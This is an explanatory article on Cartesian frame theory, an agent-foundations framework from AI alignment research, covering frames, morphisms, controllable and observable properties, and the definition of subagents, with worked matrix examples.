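# Subagents in Cartesian frame theory and their use in AI alignment

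## Embedded agents and the definition of a Cartesian frame

A Cartesian frame is a mathematical description of how an agent and its environment together produce outcomes. It consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns one possible world to each pair of options. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced Cartesian frames in 2020 as a contribution to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. One can draw the line between agent and environment in more than one place, so many frames can describe the same set of possible worlds. Much of the theory concerns how these frames relate, and in particular when one agent is a part, or subagent, of another.

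### The agent inside its world

Most formal theories of rational action start from an agent that is separate from what it acts on. In reinforcement learning, the agent repeatedly sends an action across a fixed boundary and receives an observation and a reward. The purest model of this kind is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under that mixture.

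Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents dualistic and use two characters to explain the problem with them. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy has no controller and is part of the world she wants to change. Her decision is therefore a fact about that world, and her head is far too small to hold a complete model of it. Real agents resemble Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant list four properties of an embedded agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. These properties are connected. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies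 of it, which make its inputs and outputs harder to define.

AIXI falls short here because it considers only environments that a program can compute, or at least approximate from below, and no program can do either for AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is outside the class that the first one considers.

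An obvious repair is to have the agent treat its own actions as more data, explained by the same laws as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analysed this variant and got mixed results. In an environment that only returns each action as the next percept, some sequence of actions makes the probability that the agent's predictor gives to the true percepts shrink to zero. After a standard rescaling of the probabilities, however, the predictor learns every deterministic environment. The negative result also lets an adversary pick the actions, and the agent might never pick such a sequence itself. Wyeth and Hutter view more favourably a version of AIXI with access to a "reflective oracle", which puts the agent on the same level of computability as its environments, though the agent still has unlimited computing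 power.

An agent's ability to reason about itself causes a different difficulty, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it takes the $5 because of the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If this sentence has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of the sentence is then true, and so is the second, because its condition is false. The agent's logic can therefore prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem states that whenever one can prove "if P is provable, then P", one can prove P. The sentence therefore has a proof, and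 the agent acts on it. The difficulty arises because the agent has to reason about an action it will not take, while it can work out that it will not take it.

An agent's boundary can also be unclear. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, one of them could count both bodies' actions as its own choice, or only those of its own body. Demski and Garrabrant note that the answer depends on how one draws the boundary around "yourself".

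### How the theory came about

Garrabrant published his answer on the AI Alignment Forum as a sequence of twelve posts in October and November 2020. The first, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, criticizes the usual models for treating agent and environment as primitive, with a simple and stable input-output relation between them. It also criticizes them for fixing one way of dividing the world into variables, which rules out switching to another division or level of detail. Garrabrant keeps the separation between agent and environment (hence "Cartesian", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter) but makes it a feature of one description of the world, a "frame", that other descriptions need not share.

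Ten months later, *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of the theory to philosophers. The paper offers a way to calculate with lists of available acts, which decision theory mostly takes as given when evaluating acts. By then Garrabrant had already moved on to a second theory, finite factored sets, which he discussed in a June 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*.

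### The frame

Let W be a set of possible worlds, where a world is a complete outcome or history at whatever level of detail suits the purpose. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · is a function that maps each pair of a in A and e in E to a world a · e in W.

Garrabrant's first example is a person who decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing whether it will rain. The agent and the environment each have two options, and W contains four worlds: ur (umbrella and rain), us (umbrella and sun), nr (no umbrella and rain) and ns (no umbrella and sun).

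| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns |

The person chooses the row, the weather determines the column, and the entry where they cross is the resulting world. The worlds that appear in the matrix make up the frame's image, which need not include every world in W. Both A and E may be infinite.

Garrabrant describes the elements of A as possible ways the agent can choose to be, so a row can represent a single action or a plan that covers a whole year. A column can represent the weather, another agent's choice, or a rule for how the world responds to what the agent does.

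Cartesian frames are Chu spaces, which are two-way tables whose entries come from a given set. Mathematicians study these tables together with maps that run forward on the rows and backward on the columns. Garrabrant gave them a new name because he interprets the rows as an agent's options, and this interpretation raises its own questions.

### The dual

Swap the two roles and the result is again a frame. The dual of C, written C*, has E as its agent and A as its environment, and it pairs them by e ⋆ a = a · e. On paper this transposes the matrix:

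| | umbrella | no umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| **rain** | ur | nr |
| **sun** | us | ns |

In the transposed frame, the weather is the agent and the person with the umbrella is the environment. Transposing again restores the original frame. Every definition about agents yields a mirror definition about environments, so the two don't have to be developed separately. However, the mathematics includes no test for which set should be called the agent. The judgement that the weather doesn't make decisions has to come from outside the frame.

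### Morphisms

A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and every f in F.

The function g maps each option of C's agent to an option of D's agent, h maps each option of D's environment to an option of C's environment, and the resulting world must be the same whichever function one applies.

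Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway, in rainy, cloudy or sunny weather. The "worlds" are numbers for how much she likes each outcome. The seaside road gets her there on time with a good view if it is sunny (7), on time without the view if cloudy (5), and late without the view if it rains (1). The highway always gets her there on time (5). Then she discovers a country road that is as fast as the highway and has a nice view in all weathers (6).

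| | rainy | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **country** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Let C be the frame with the first two rows and D the frame with all three. In one morphism from C to D, g sends seaside to seaside and highway to highway, and h sends each kind of weather to itself. For the seaside road in rain, both sides of the equation equal 1, and the two sides are also equal for the other five pairs. There is no morphism from D to C, because it would have to send the country road to a row of sixes, and C contains no six.

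The backward direction of h makes sense when the two environments differ. Suppose the driver moves somewhere it never rains, and let D now be the first two rows without the rainy column. There is still a morphism from C to D, because h can send cloudy to cloudy and sunny to sunny. A function in the other direction would have to send rain to something in D, and nothing there matches it. A morphism from C to D therefore means, roughly, that D's agent is at least as well placed as C's, because it has a match for each of C's options and faces nothing that C's agent did not. This interpretation fails in extreme cases. For example, every frame has a morphism to a frame with one agent option and no environment options, since there is no pair to check.

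Composing two morphisms gives another morphism, so the frames over W and their morphisms form a category, a collection of objects connected by arrows that can be chained together. The definition of a subagent uses this structure.

### When two frames describe the same situation

If g and h are both one-to-one correspondences, the two frames are isomorphic, so they differ only in their labels. Isomorphism is too strict for most purposes. Suppose the person in the first example owns a red umbrella and a blue one, while W records only whether there is an umbrella.

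| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **red umbrella** | ur | us |
| **blue umbrella** | ur | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns |

Three rows cannot correspond one-to-one with two, so this frame is not isomorphic to the original. Yet the person can bring about the same things in both. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore count two of the agent's options as duplicates if they lead to the same world in every environment, and two environments as duplicates if they lead to the same world under every option. Merging the duplicates gives the frame's biextensional collapse. Two frames C and D are biextensionally equivalent, written C ≃ D, if their collapses are isomorphic.

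They also show how to define the same relation using only morphisms, without merging anything. C and D are equivalent if there is a morphism from C to D and another from D to C such that each round trip sends every option to itself or to a duplicate. In the umbrella case, one morphism sends both colours to "umbrella" and the other sends "umbrella" to "red umbrella". The blue umbrella comes back as the red one, and no entry of the matrix changes. Nearly everything in the theory holds up to this equivalence, so the theory distinguishes options by their results and ignores their names and how the agent carries them out.

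### Describing the world in less detail

Whether two options are duplicates depends on how much detail the worlds in W include. If they included the colour of the umbrella, the red and blue options would have different rows. Coarsening reduces this detail using a function p from W onto a set V of less detailed worlds. It leaves the frame's A and E unchanged and replaces every entry a · e with p(a · e).

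Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an agent that is about to receive a snack and may or may not ask for chocolate. The worlds are apple, orange and chocolate. The environment options differ in which snacks are available.

| | only oranges | only apples | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
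| **do not ask** | orange | apple | orange | apple |

No two rows or columns are alike. If p instead records only how much the agent enjoys the snack (2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate), the first two columns become identical, and so do the last two. The collapse is then a smaller frame.

| | fruit only | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | 2 | 3 |
| **do not ask** | 2 | 2 |

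Coarsening removes the kind of fruit, along with a distinction between environments that made no difference to the decision. Frames that were equivalent before coarsening stay equivalent, but no general rule can restore the lost information, because a 2 might have been an apple or an orange.

Garrabrant and colleagues connect this with an old difficulty in decision theory, Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds. People make decisions using a simplified picture of their situation, and Savage asked what guarantees that the best act in that picture would also be the best in a fuller one. Frames provide a way to write down both pictures and state exactly how one arises from the other, but they don't guarantee that the best act is the same in both.

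### Frames and game matrices

A frame looks much like the normal form of a game, a table whose rows and columns are the strategies of two players and whose entries list their payoffs. Choosing a utility function for the agent and another for the environment, then replacing each world with its pair of utilities, turns a frame into such a table. This is a coarsening, because different worlds can have the same pair of utilities. Garrabrant concedes that it is a little strange to give the environment a utility function.

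In both kinds of table, a row is a strategy, which may contain many moves. Garrabrant illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. Suppose the sum is 12 and the first player may offer 6 or 3. A strategy for the second player fixes a reply to each offer, so there are four: accept both, accept only the 6, accept only the 3, or reject both. The table does not show that one player moves first or that the other hears the offer before replying. Garrabrant describes much of his project as an attempt to recover this structure of time and information from the table.

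The entries in a Cartesian frame's table are worlds, whereas those in a game's table are payoffs. Game theory studies how players will or should act, but a frame comes with no such theory. A game also has a fixed list of separate players, while many frames can be defined over the same set of worlds, and their agents may overlap or contain one another.

### What the theory assumes and what it leaves out

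Garrabrant takes three things as basic: an agent's ability to choose freely among options, the ways those options can correspond to histories of the world, and a notion of when two histories count as the same in a coarser model. He hopes to derive the rest from these, including inputs, outputs, time and an agent that persists through time. Free choice is the most important of the three, and Garrabrant and colleagues connect it to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases".

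A Cartesian frame specifies an outcome for every option, including those the agent does not take, which is a large assumption for an embedded agent. The five-and-ten problem, written as a frame, has two rows and one column, with $5 in one row and $10 in the other. The puzzle disappears because whoever wrote the matrix already knew what would follow from the option the agent does not take, which the proof-searching agent could not work out soundly. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) adopts frames as its model of agents because they have many of the benefits of both dualistic and embedded models. That is fair about the boundary between agent and environment, which a frame allows one to move, but a frame is as dualistic as AIXI when it comes to counterfactuals.

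Newcomb's problem, which Garrabrant and colleagues use to introduce decision matrices, shows that a player's choice can depend on how the modeler sets up the matrix. A predictor has placed a large sum in an opaque box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone and leave a transparent box containing a small sum. The usual matrix has two rows (one box or both) and two columns (the opaque box is full or empty). A frame assigns a world to every combination of row and column, so this matrix includes a world in which the player takes both boxes and finds both full, which a perfect predictor rules out. Their paper uses only the usual matrix, but the definition also allows a frame with the single column "the predictor is right", in which taking one box yields the large sum and taking both yields the small one. A player who compares rows will take both boxes in the first frame and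 one box in the second, and the theory does not rank the two frames.

Cartesian frames also do not identify agents. A frame applies once someone has decided to treat part of the world as an agent. Rohin Shah, who summarised the sequence in his Alignment Newsletter, told readers not to expect a result that would let them pick out the agents in a neural network.

Cartesian frames also deliberately omit probabilities and utilities. The umbrella frame doesn't specify how likely rain is, whether the person dislikes getting wet or whether they will take the umbrella. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding a probability measure over environments as future work, since without one the theory cannot express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility. They expect utilities to be easier to add, and the snack example, where numbers for enjoyment stand in for worlds, already partly does this. Until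 then, the theory describes what an option guarantees, whichever column is the actual environment.

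## What an agent can control and what it can observe

Most models of agents start with outputs, such as motor signals, and inputs, such as sensor readings. A Cartesian frame contains neither, so Garrabrant defines substitutes for both in terms of the matrix. He replaces outputs with facts about the world that the agent can force to be either true or false, and inputs with facts on which the agent can make its behaviour depend. One advantage is that nobody has to decide whether a speaker's output is her mouth movements or her words, since she may be able to force facts of both kinds.

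### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

A property of the world is the set S of possible worlds in which it holds. In the umbrella example, "the person has an umbrella" is {ur, us} and "it rains" is {ur, nr}. The four worlds give 16 properties, including the empty set, which holds in no world, and W, which holds in every world.

For a frame C = (A, E, ·), Garrabrant defines three collections of properties:

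- Ensure(C) contains S if some a in A gives a world a · e in S for every e in E.
- Prevent(C) contains S if some a in A gives a world a · e outside S for every e in E.
- Ctrl(C), the collection of controllable properties, contains S if Ensure(C) and Prevent(C) both contain it.

The agent can ensure S if at least one row of the matrix lies entirely inside S, and can prevent S if at least one row lies entirely outside it.

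In the original umbrella matrix, the "umbrella" row contains ur and us. The person can therefore ensure {ur, us} and any larger set, such as {ur, us, ns}, which means "there is an umbrella or the sun shines". By the same reasoning, the "no umbrella" row lets them ensure {nr, ns} and any larger set, giving seven ensurable properties in total. Preventing a property is the same as ensuring its opposite, so there are also seven preventable properties. Only {ur, us} and {nr, ns} are both ensurable and preventable, so the person controls only whether they have an umbrella. They can ensure "umbrella or sun" by taking the umbrella, but they cannot prevent it, because it is also true if they leave the umbrella at home and the sun shines.

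An agent never loses control by gaining options or by facing fewer possible environments. Adding options leaves the existing rows in the matrix, and removing environments only deletes entries from them, so any row that lay inside S still does.

### Observing

Garrabrant defines observation through conditional policies. Take a property S and two of the agent's options, a₀ and a₁. An option a implements the policy "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁" if, for every e in E,

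- a · e = a₀ · e whenever a · e is in S, and
- a · e = a₁ · e whenever a · e is not in S.

The agent can observe S if it has such an option a for every pair a₀ and a₁ in A. Obs(C) is the set of all properties the agent can observe. For example, an agent can observe rain if, for any two options, it can do one in the rain and the other in the sun. The definition does not mention sensors or beliefs. Rohin Shah compares this to a neural network whose "choice" is the setting of its parameters. Different settings can make the network's output depend on its input in arbitrary ways, so in this sense the network observes its input.

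The person in the original matrix cannot observe rain, because the matrix has no row for "umbrella if it rains, otherwise no umbrella", which would have the entries ur and ns. If the person can look outside before choosing, the matrix gains this row and its opposite.

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns |
| **umbrella only if it rains** | ur | ns |
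| **umbrella only if it is sunny** | nr | us |

For any two rows, there is now a row that matches one of them under rain and the other under sun. The person can therefore observe {ur, nr} and {us, ns}. The new rows also let them control {ur, ns}, "the umbrella matches the weather", and {nr, us}, "the umbrella is the wrong choice for the weather". Of the 16 properties, six contain exactly two worlds. The person controls four of these and observes the other two.

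Nothing in the matrix distinguishes the first two rows as real actions from the last two as policies built from them. Garrabrant points out that one could equally start from "match the weather" and "mismatch the weather". Plain "umbrella" would then be a conditional policy, since it means matching when it rains and mismatching when it is sunny.

If an agent can observe S and T, it can also observe "not S", "S and T" and "S or T". For "S or T", the agent first finds an option a₂ that implements "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁", and then an option a₃ that implements "a₀ if T, otherwise a₂". Option a₃ copies a₀ when S or T holds, and copies a₁ when neither does. An agent's observations therefore include both its raw sensory data and what follows logically from that data.

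### Forcing outcomes in game theory

Social choice theory and game theory already had a notion much like "ensure". An effectivity function lists, for each coalition of players, the sets of outcomes that the coalition can force. Coalition logic expresses the same idea with formulas stating that a given coalition can make a given proposition true. If a frame's agent is one coalition and its environment is everyone else, one standard definition of forcing is the same as the definition of Ensure. Researchers had also proposed applying Chu spaces, the mathematical structures behind Cartesian frames, to game theory, as *Big Toy Models* (2009) notes.

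Game theorists distinguish two kinds of power. A coalition may have one strategy that works against everything the others might do, or it may only have a suitable reply to each thing they might do. An agent can ensure an outcome only if it has the first kind of power. In the original umbrella matrix, the person has one option that matches rain and another that matches sun, but no single option that matches both. Once they can see the weather, "umbrella only if it rains" is such an option, so they can ensure a match.

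Two agents can ensure the same properties of the world but differ in what they can observe. Suppose one frame has a single row, with entries heads and tails, and another has that row and its reverse, tails and heads. Both agents can ensure only the trivial property "heads or tails". The agent with one row can observe whether the coin lands heads, because any policy made from its only option is that same option. The agent with two rows cannot, because neither row implements the policy "the first row if heads, otherwise the second". In the column where the first row gives tails and the second gives heads, a result of heads would have to match the first row, which gives tails. A result of tails would have to match the second row, which gives heads.

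If the result there were heads, the policy would call for the first row, which gives tails. If it were tails, the policy would call for the second row, which gives heads.

### Why no property is both controllable and observable

The same contradiction arises for any property that an agent controls. Garrabrant proves in five steps that if E is nonempty, Ctrl(C) and Obs(C) have no property in common.

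1. Suppose the agent can both control and observe S, and pick any e in E.
2. The agent can ensure S, so it has an option a₁ with a₁ · e in S. It can also prevent S, so it has an option a₀ with a₀ · e outside S.
3. The agent can observe S, so it has an option a that implements "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁". In environment e, this policy makes S false if it is true and true if it is false.
4. If a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e, which is outside S.
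5. If a · e is outside S, then a · e = a₁ · e, which is in S. Both cases are impossible, so there is no such S.

Shah likens the policy in step 3 to the sentence "this sentence is false". No option could implement the policy, however skilled or well informed the agent is.

Step 1 requires the environment to be nonempty. If a frame has rows but no columns, every condition of the form "for every e in E" holds automatically, and the agent both controls and observes every property.

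The argument requires only one column in which one option makes S true and another makes it false. It therefore also proves something stronger: if the agent can observe S, each column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it, so the environment alone determines whether S holds. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the original umbrella matrix, the weather alone determines whether it rains, but the person still can't observe rain because the two conditional rows are missing.

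An agent can therefore both ensure and observe a property S only if S is inevitable. If some entry of the matrix lies outside S, the row that ensures S has an entry inside S in the same column. That column is mixed, so the agent cannot observe S.

### The meteor, the bystander and the all-powerful agent

Garrabrant tests the definitions on cases where they give odd results. In one, a meteor may strike before the person is born, so the person never decides whether to carry an umbrella. This adds a fifth world, m, and a third column to the matrix in which the person can see the weather.

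| | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us | m |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns | m |
| **umbrella only if it rains** | ur | ns | m |
| **umbrella only if it is sunny** | nr | us | m |

Every row now contains m, so any property the person can ensure must include m, and any property they can prevent must exclude it. No property can both include and exclude m, so the person controls nothing, even though they choose as freely as before on any day without a meteor. They can still ensure {ur, us, m}, the property that if there is no meteor, there is an umbrella.

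Garrabrant replies that one could count ensurable properties as the agent's outputs, which would avoid the result. He prefers controllable properties because they behave better elsewhere in the theory, and because one can still say what the agent controls assuming there is no meteor. This reply is reasonable, but it makes any claim about control depend on which columns the modeler includes. A frame has no probabilities, so a meteor with a one-in-a-billion chance removes control as completely as a likely one.

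The person can also observe whether the meteor strikes, even though they don't exist in the world where it does. All options give the same result in that column, so every conditional policy is trivially satisfied there.

The powerless bystander is a more extreme case. This agent has one option, and the environment settles both the umbrella and the weather.

| | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | no umbrella, sun |
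|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the only option** | ur | nr | us | ns |

The bystander has only one option, so it controls nothing. It observes all 16 properties, because choosing "the only option if S, otherwise the only option" just means taking that option, which it can always do. In the dual of this frame, the agent's choice alone determines the world.

| | the only environment |
|---|---|
| **umbrella, rain** | ur |
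| **no umbrella, rain** | nr |
| **umbrella, sun** | us |
| **no umbrella, sun** | ns |

This agent can control every property except the empty set and W, which are the only two it can observe. The counts for all five matrices follow.

| Matrix | Properties | Ensurable | Controllable | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **original** | 16 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| **with a view of the weather** | 16 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
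| **with a meteor** | 32 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| **bystander** | 16 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| **all-powerful** | 16 | 15 | 14 | 2 |

In Cartesian frame theory, a powerless agent can observe everything and an all-powerful agent can observe nothing, the reverse of what one would expect. Garrabrant explains that the theory is about choices, so the closest thing to an input is whatever an agent can condition its choices on. The powerless agent has no choices that ignorance could affect. The all-powerful agent has so many options that it could always make false whatever it tried to condition on, for example by making it sunny if it rains.

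"Observable" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. A stone, written as a frame with one row, counts as observing everything. Someone who must always carry an umbrella counts as observing the rain, but no longer does once they are free to leave the umbrella at home, unless they can also see the sky. An agent can lose observables by gaining options, although it can never lose control that way. The size of Obs(C) therefore doesn't measure how much an agent knows.

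### All or nothing

Shah calls observability a "very black-or-white criterion", because one missing policy is enough to make a property unobservable. For example, removing the row "umbrella only if it is sunny" from the matrix with a view of the weather makes rain unobservable. The person can still take the umbrella exactly when it rains, which is ordinarily good evidence of having seen the weather, but the definition requires that they also be able to do the reverse. Hardly anyone would want that policy, but the definition still requires it because the frame contains no preferences.

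If the person then gives up plain "umbrella" as well, rain becomes observable again. The two remaining rows, "no umbrella" and "umbrella only if it rains", differ only in the rain column, so every policy that chooses between them based on rain is the same as one of them. The person can now observe more, despite having fewer options and no more information.

Garrabrant mentions a more general notion that would apply to two properties S and T that never hold together but need not cover every case. The agent can distinguish S from T if, for any options a₀ and a₁, it has an option that gives the result of a₀ whenever S holds, the result of a₁ whenever T holds, and the result of either one in worlds where neither holds. This would suit an agent that can tell heavy rain from bright sun but is unsure about drizzle. It still requires a policy for every pair of options, so it would not help the person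 who lacks "umbrella only if it is sunny". Garrabrant uses the simpler definition, though he hopes that deriving inputs and outputs from the matrix will make approximate versions of them easier to find.

*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* relaxes the similarly strict definition of control. It extends frames to many agents and defines "manageability", which concerns whether an agent can ensure a property with a given level of certainty if the other agents behave in particular ways. A person facing an unlikely meteor could then have a high degree of influence over the umbrella instead of none, but someone has to supply the probabilities.

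### Observation and the level of detail

Checking a fact takes effort, and that effort may change the world. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth post in Garrabrant's sequence, shows how this affects observability. An AI receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. Working out the answer uses energy and heats the machine, but the AI can also answer without thinking, with or without wasting energy first. Each world specifies whether the number is prime, whether the answer is right, and whether the machine is hot.

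| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| **compute, answer correctly** | right, hot | right, hot |
| **compute, answer incorrectly** | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| **say "prime" without thinking** | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| **say "not prime" without thinking** | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| **waste energy, say "prime"** | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| **waste energy, say "not prime"** | wrong, hot | right, hot |

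If coarsening removes the temperature, the two energy-wasting rows duplicate the two unthinking ones, and the four distinct rows cover every combination of right and wrong answers. The resulting matrix has the same structure as the umbrella matrix with a view of the weather, so the AI can observe whether the number is prime.

With the temperature included, the AI cannot observe whether the number is prime. The policy "say 'prime' without thinking if the number is prime, otherwise say 'not prime' without thinking" would need a row that is right and cool in both columns, but the only row that is right in both columns is hot, because the AI had to compute the answer.

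If an agent can observe a property in the detailed description, it can also observe the corresponding property in any coarser description that still expresses it. But an agent may be able to observe a property in a coarser description and not in the detailed one, as happens here. Control doesn't differ in this way. If both descriptions can express a property, an agent controls it in one exactly when it controls it in the other.

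The two cool rows cause the failure. If the AI always ran hot, its four remaining options would cover every combination even with temperature recorded, so it could observe primality. The definition requires a conditional policy to reproduce the original options exactly, including side effects unrelated to the answer. When an agent is part of the world being described, a sufficiently detailed description will usually include some trace of the agent's thinking. The agent may be able to observe very little at that level of detail, so a claim that it observes something should specify which details the description ignores.

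### Plasticity and empowerment

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses information theory to show a related tension between influence and responsiveness. In the paper's model, an agent and an environment take turns, with the agent sending actions and the environment sending observations. Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions influence its later observations, and plasticity measures how much its observations influence its later actions.

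Both use a version of directed information, which measures the influence of one sequence of signals, X, on another, Y. In its basic form it is

I(X → Y) = the sum over i of I(X₁ … Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁ … Yᵢ₋₁).

Each term is the amount that the X signals so far reveal about the next Y signal, beyond what the earlier Y signals revealed. In empowerment, X is the actions and Y is the observations, and the measure is the largest value that any agent in a given set achieves. Plasticity swaps X and Y and is the largest value over a set of environments. Abel and colleagues generalise the formula to any two stretches of time.

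An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, because swapping agent and environment turns empowerment into plasticity. In poker, for example, each player's capacity to respond is the other's capacity to influence. For a given agent and environment, the agent's empowerment and plasticity add up to the total information that its actions and observations share, given what came earlier. The maximum total depends on the lengths of the two intervals of actions and observations, and on how many different signals each side can send. More empowerment therefore leaves less room for plasticity over the same intervals, and if either reaches the maximum, the other is zero.

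Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of n + 1 rooms, each with a light and a lever. In room i, pulling the lever changes the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a coin toss decides it. In room 0, the mouse has no influence on the light and receives the most new information from it. In room n, the mouse controls the light completely and learns nothing from it about the coin. The rooms in between give intermediate amounts of control and information.

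Frames have a similar relation between control and observation, but it holds in only one direction. If an agent can observe a property that is neither inevitable nor impossible, the environment controls that property, because some column lies inside it and another lies outside it. But the environment can also control a property that the agent does not observe. In the original umbrella matrix, the weather controls whether it rains, but the person does not observe it. Garrabrant's theorem also concerns single properties, and it does not limit how many different properties an agent may control and observe. Abel and colleagues instead limit the total influence in both directions, without specifying which facts it concerns.

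The two approaches give the same result for the all-powerful agent but different results for the bystander. A deterministic environment corresponds to a single column and forces plasticity to zero, just as the all-powerful agent observes only trivial properties. An agent that always acts the same way also has zero plasticity, since nothing it receives affects what it does, but in a frame with one option, every property is observable. Plasticity measures how much an agent's behaviour actually responds to what it receives, while observability depends on whether any conditional policy is missing from its options. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment, and by that test the bystander would not be an agent.

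## What makes one agent a subagent of another

Control and observation concern a single frame. To express that one agent is part of another, Garrabrant compares two frames over the same set of worlds W. He defines the relation in *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, a later post in his 2020 sequence. "C is a subagent of D", written C ◃ D, is shorthand for "C's agent is a subagent of D's agent".

Garrabrant wants "subagent" to cover two relationships. A football player is a subagent of the team, and a person who has committed never to take a certain action is a subagent of their earlier self, who had more options. He makes the philosophical claim that we should think of these primarily as one concept, and cites the simplicity of his definition as partial support. Early drafts of *Embedded Agency* already used "subagent" in the titles of two sections, one on keeping an agent's parts aligned with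 the whole and one on delegating to another agent.

In both cases, the smaller agent affects the world only through what the larger agent does. The player influences the match by influencing how the team plays. The committed person does things that the uncommitted person could also have done.

### Covering the environment

Garrabrant gives three equivalent definitions of a subagent, and the covering definition is the easiest to check. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be Cartesian frames. Then C is a subagent of D, written C ◃ D, if for every e in E there is an f in F and a morphism (g, h) from C to D such that h(f) = e.

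The function h runs backward, from D's environment to C's, so each column of C must come from a column of D by some morphism. Different columns may use different morphisms. For a column e that comes from f, the morphism equation gives

a · e = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A.

Each option of C's agent therefore has the effect of some option of D's agent. The same g must work for every f in F, so the translation from a to g(a) cannot depend on what D's environment does.

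Suppose the driver who can take the seaside road, the highway or the country road commits to not taking the country road. The morphism that sends each remaining road and each kind of weather to itself reaches all three weather columns, so the driver with two roads is a subagent of the driver with three.

C's agent is a subagent of D's only if every world in C's matrix also appears in D's. A morphism from C to D doesn't guarantee this. When the two-road driver moves somewhere it never rains, there is a morphism from her old frame to her new one. But the rainy column of the old frame contains a 1 and the new frame has no 1, so no morphism reaches that column, and the old driver is not a subagent of the new one.

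The definition also limits what a subagent can do. Suppose C ◃ D, E is nonempty, and C's agent can ensure a property S with option a. Then there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D, and g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f) is in S for every f, so D's agent can ensure S with g(a). The same argument works for preventing, so D's agent controls everything that C's agent controls. For example, the person who cannot see the weather is a subagent of the person who can, but the reverse is false because only the person who can see the weather has an option that ensures their umbrella matches it.

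### The football player's game

The currying definition describes how the smaller agent influences the larger one. It uses a third frame, Z, whose "worlds" are the options of D's agent. Garrabrant explains it with the football player but gives no matrix, so the following match is invented. The team has three options, and the opponents can press forward or sit deep.

| **The team's frame, D** | opponents press | opponents sit deep |
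|---|---|---|
| **through ball** | goal | no goal |
| **back pass** | no goal | no goal |
| **long shot** | no goal | goal |

One player has the ball and can pass or shoot. If she passes, the result depends on whether her teammate runs forward or stays back.

| **The game within the team, Z** | teammate runs | teammate stays |
|---|---|---|
| **pass** | through ball | back pass |
| **shoot** | long shot | long shot |

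The entries of Z are rows of D. Looking up each entry in D gives the player's own frame, whose environment includes both her teammate and the opponents.

| **The player's frame, C** | runs, press | runs, sit deep | stays, press | stays, sit deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **pass** | goal | no goal | no goal | no goal |
| **shoot** | no goal | goal | no goal | goal |

Garrabrant describes Z as a "zoomed-in" picture of the player among her teammates and C as a "zoomed-out" picture of her in the whole match. In symbols, if Z = (Y, X, ⋄) is a frame over B, the combined frame is

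D°(Z) = (Y, X × F, •), where y • (x, f) = (y ⋄ x) ⋆ f.

X × F is the set of all pairs (x, f), where x is here a teammate's behaviour and f is an opponents' plan. By the currying definition, C ◃ D if there is some Z over B such that C ≃ D°(Z). C's agent plays the game Z, and the game's outcome is what D's agent does. Currying means treating a function of several inputs as a series of functions that take the inputs one at a time.

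The player has less control than the team. The team can prevent a goal by playing a back pass, but the player cannot prevent one on her own, because her pass becomes a through ball if her teammate runs, and her shot may go in if the opponents sit deep.

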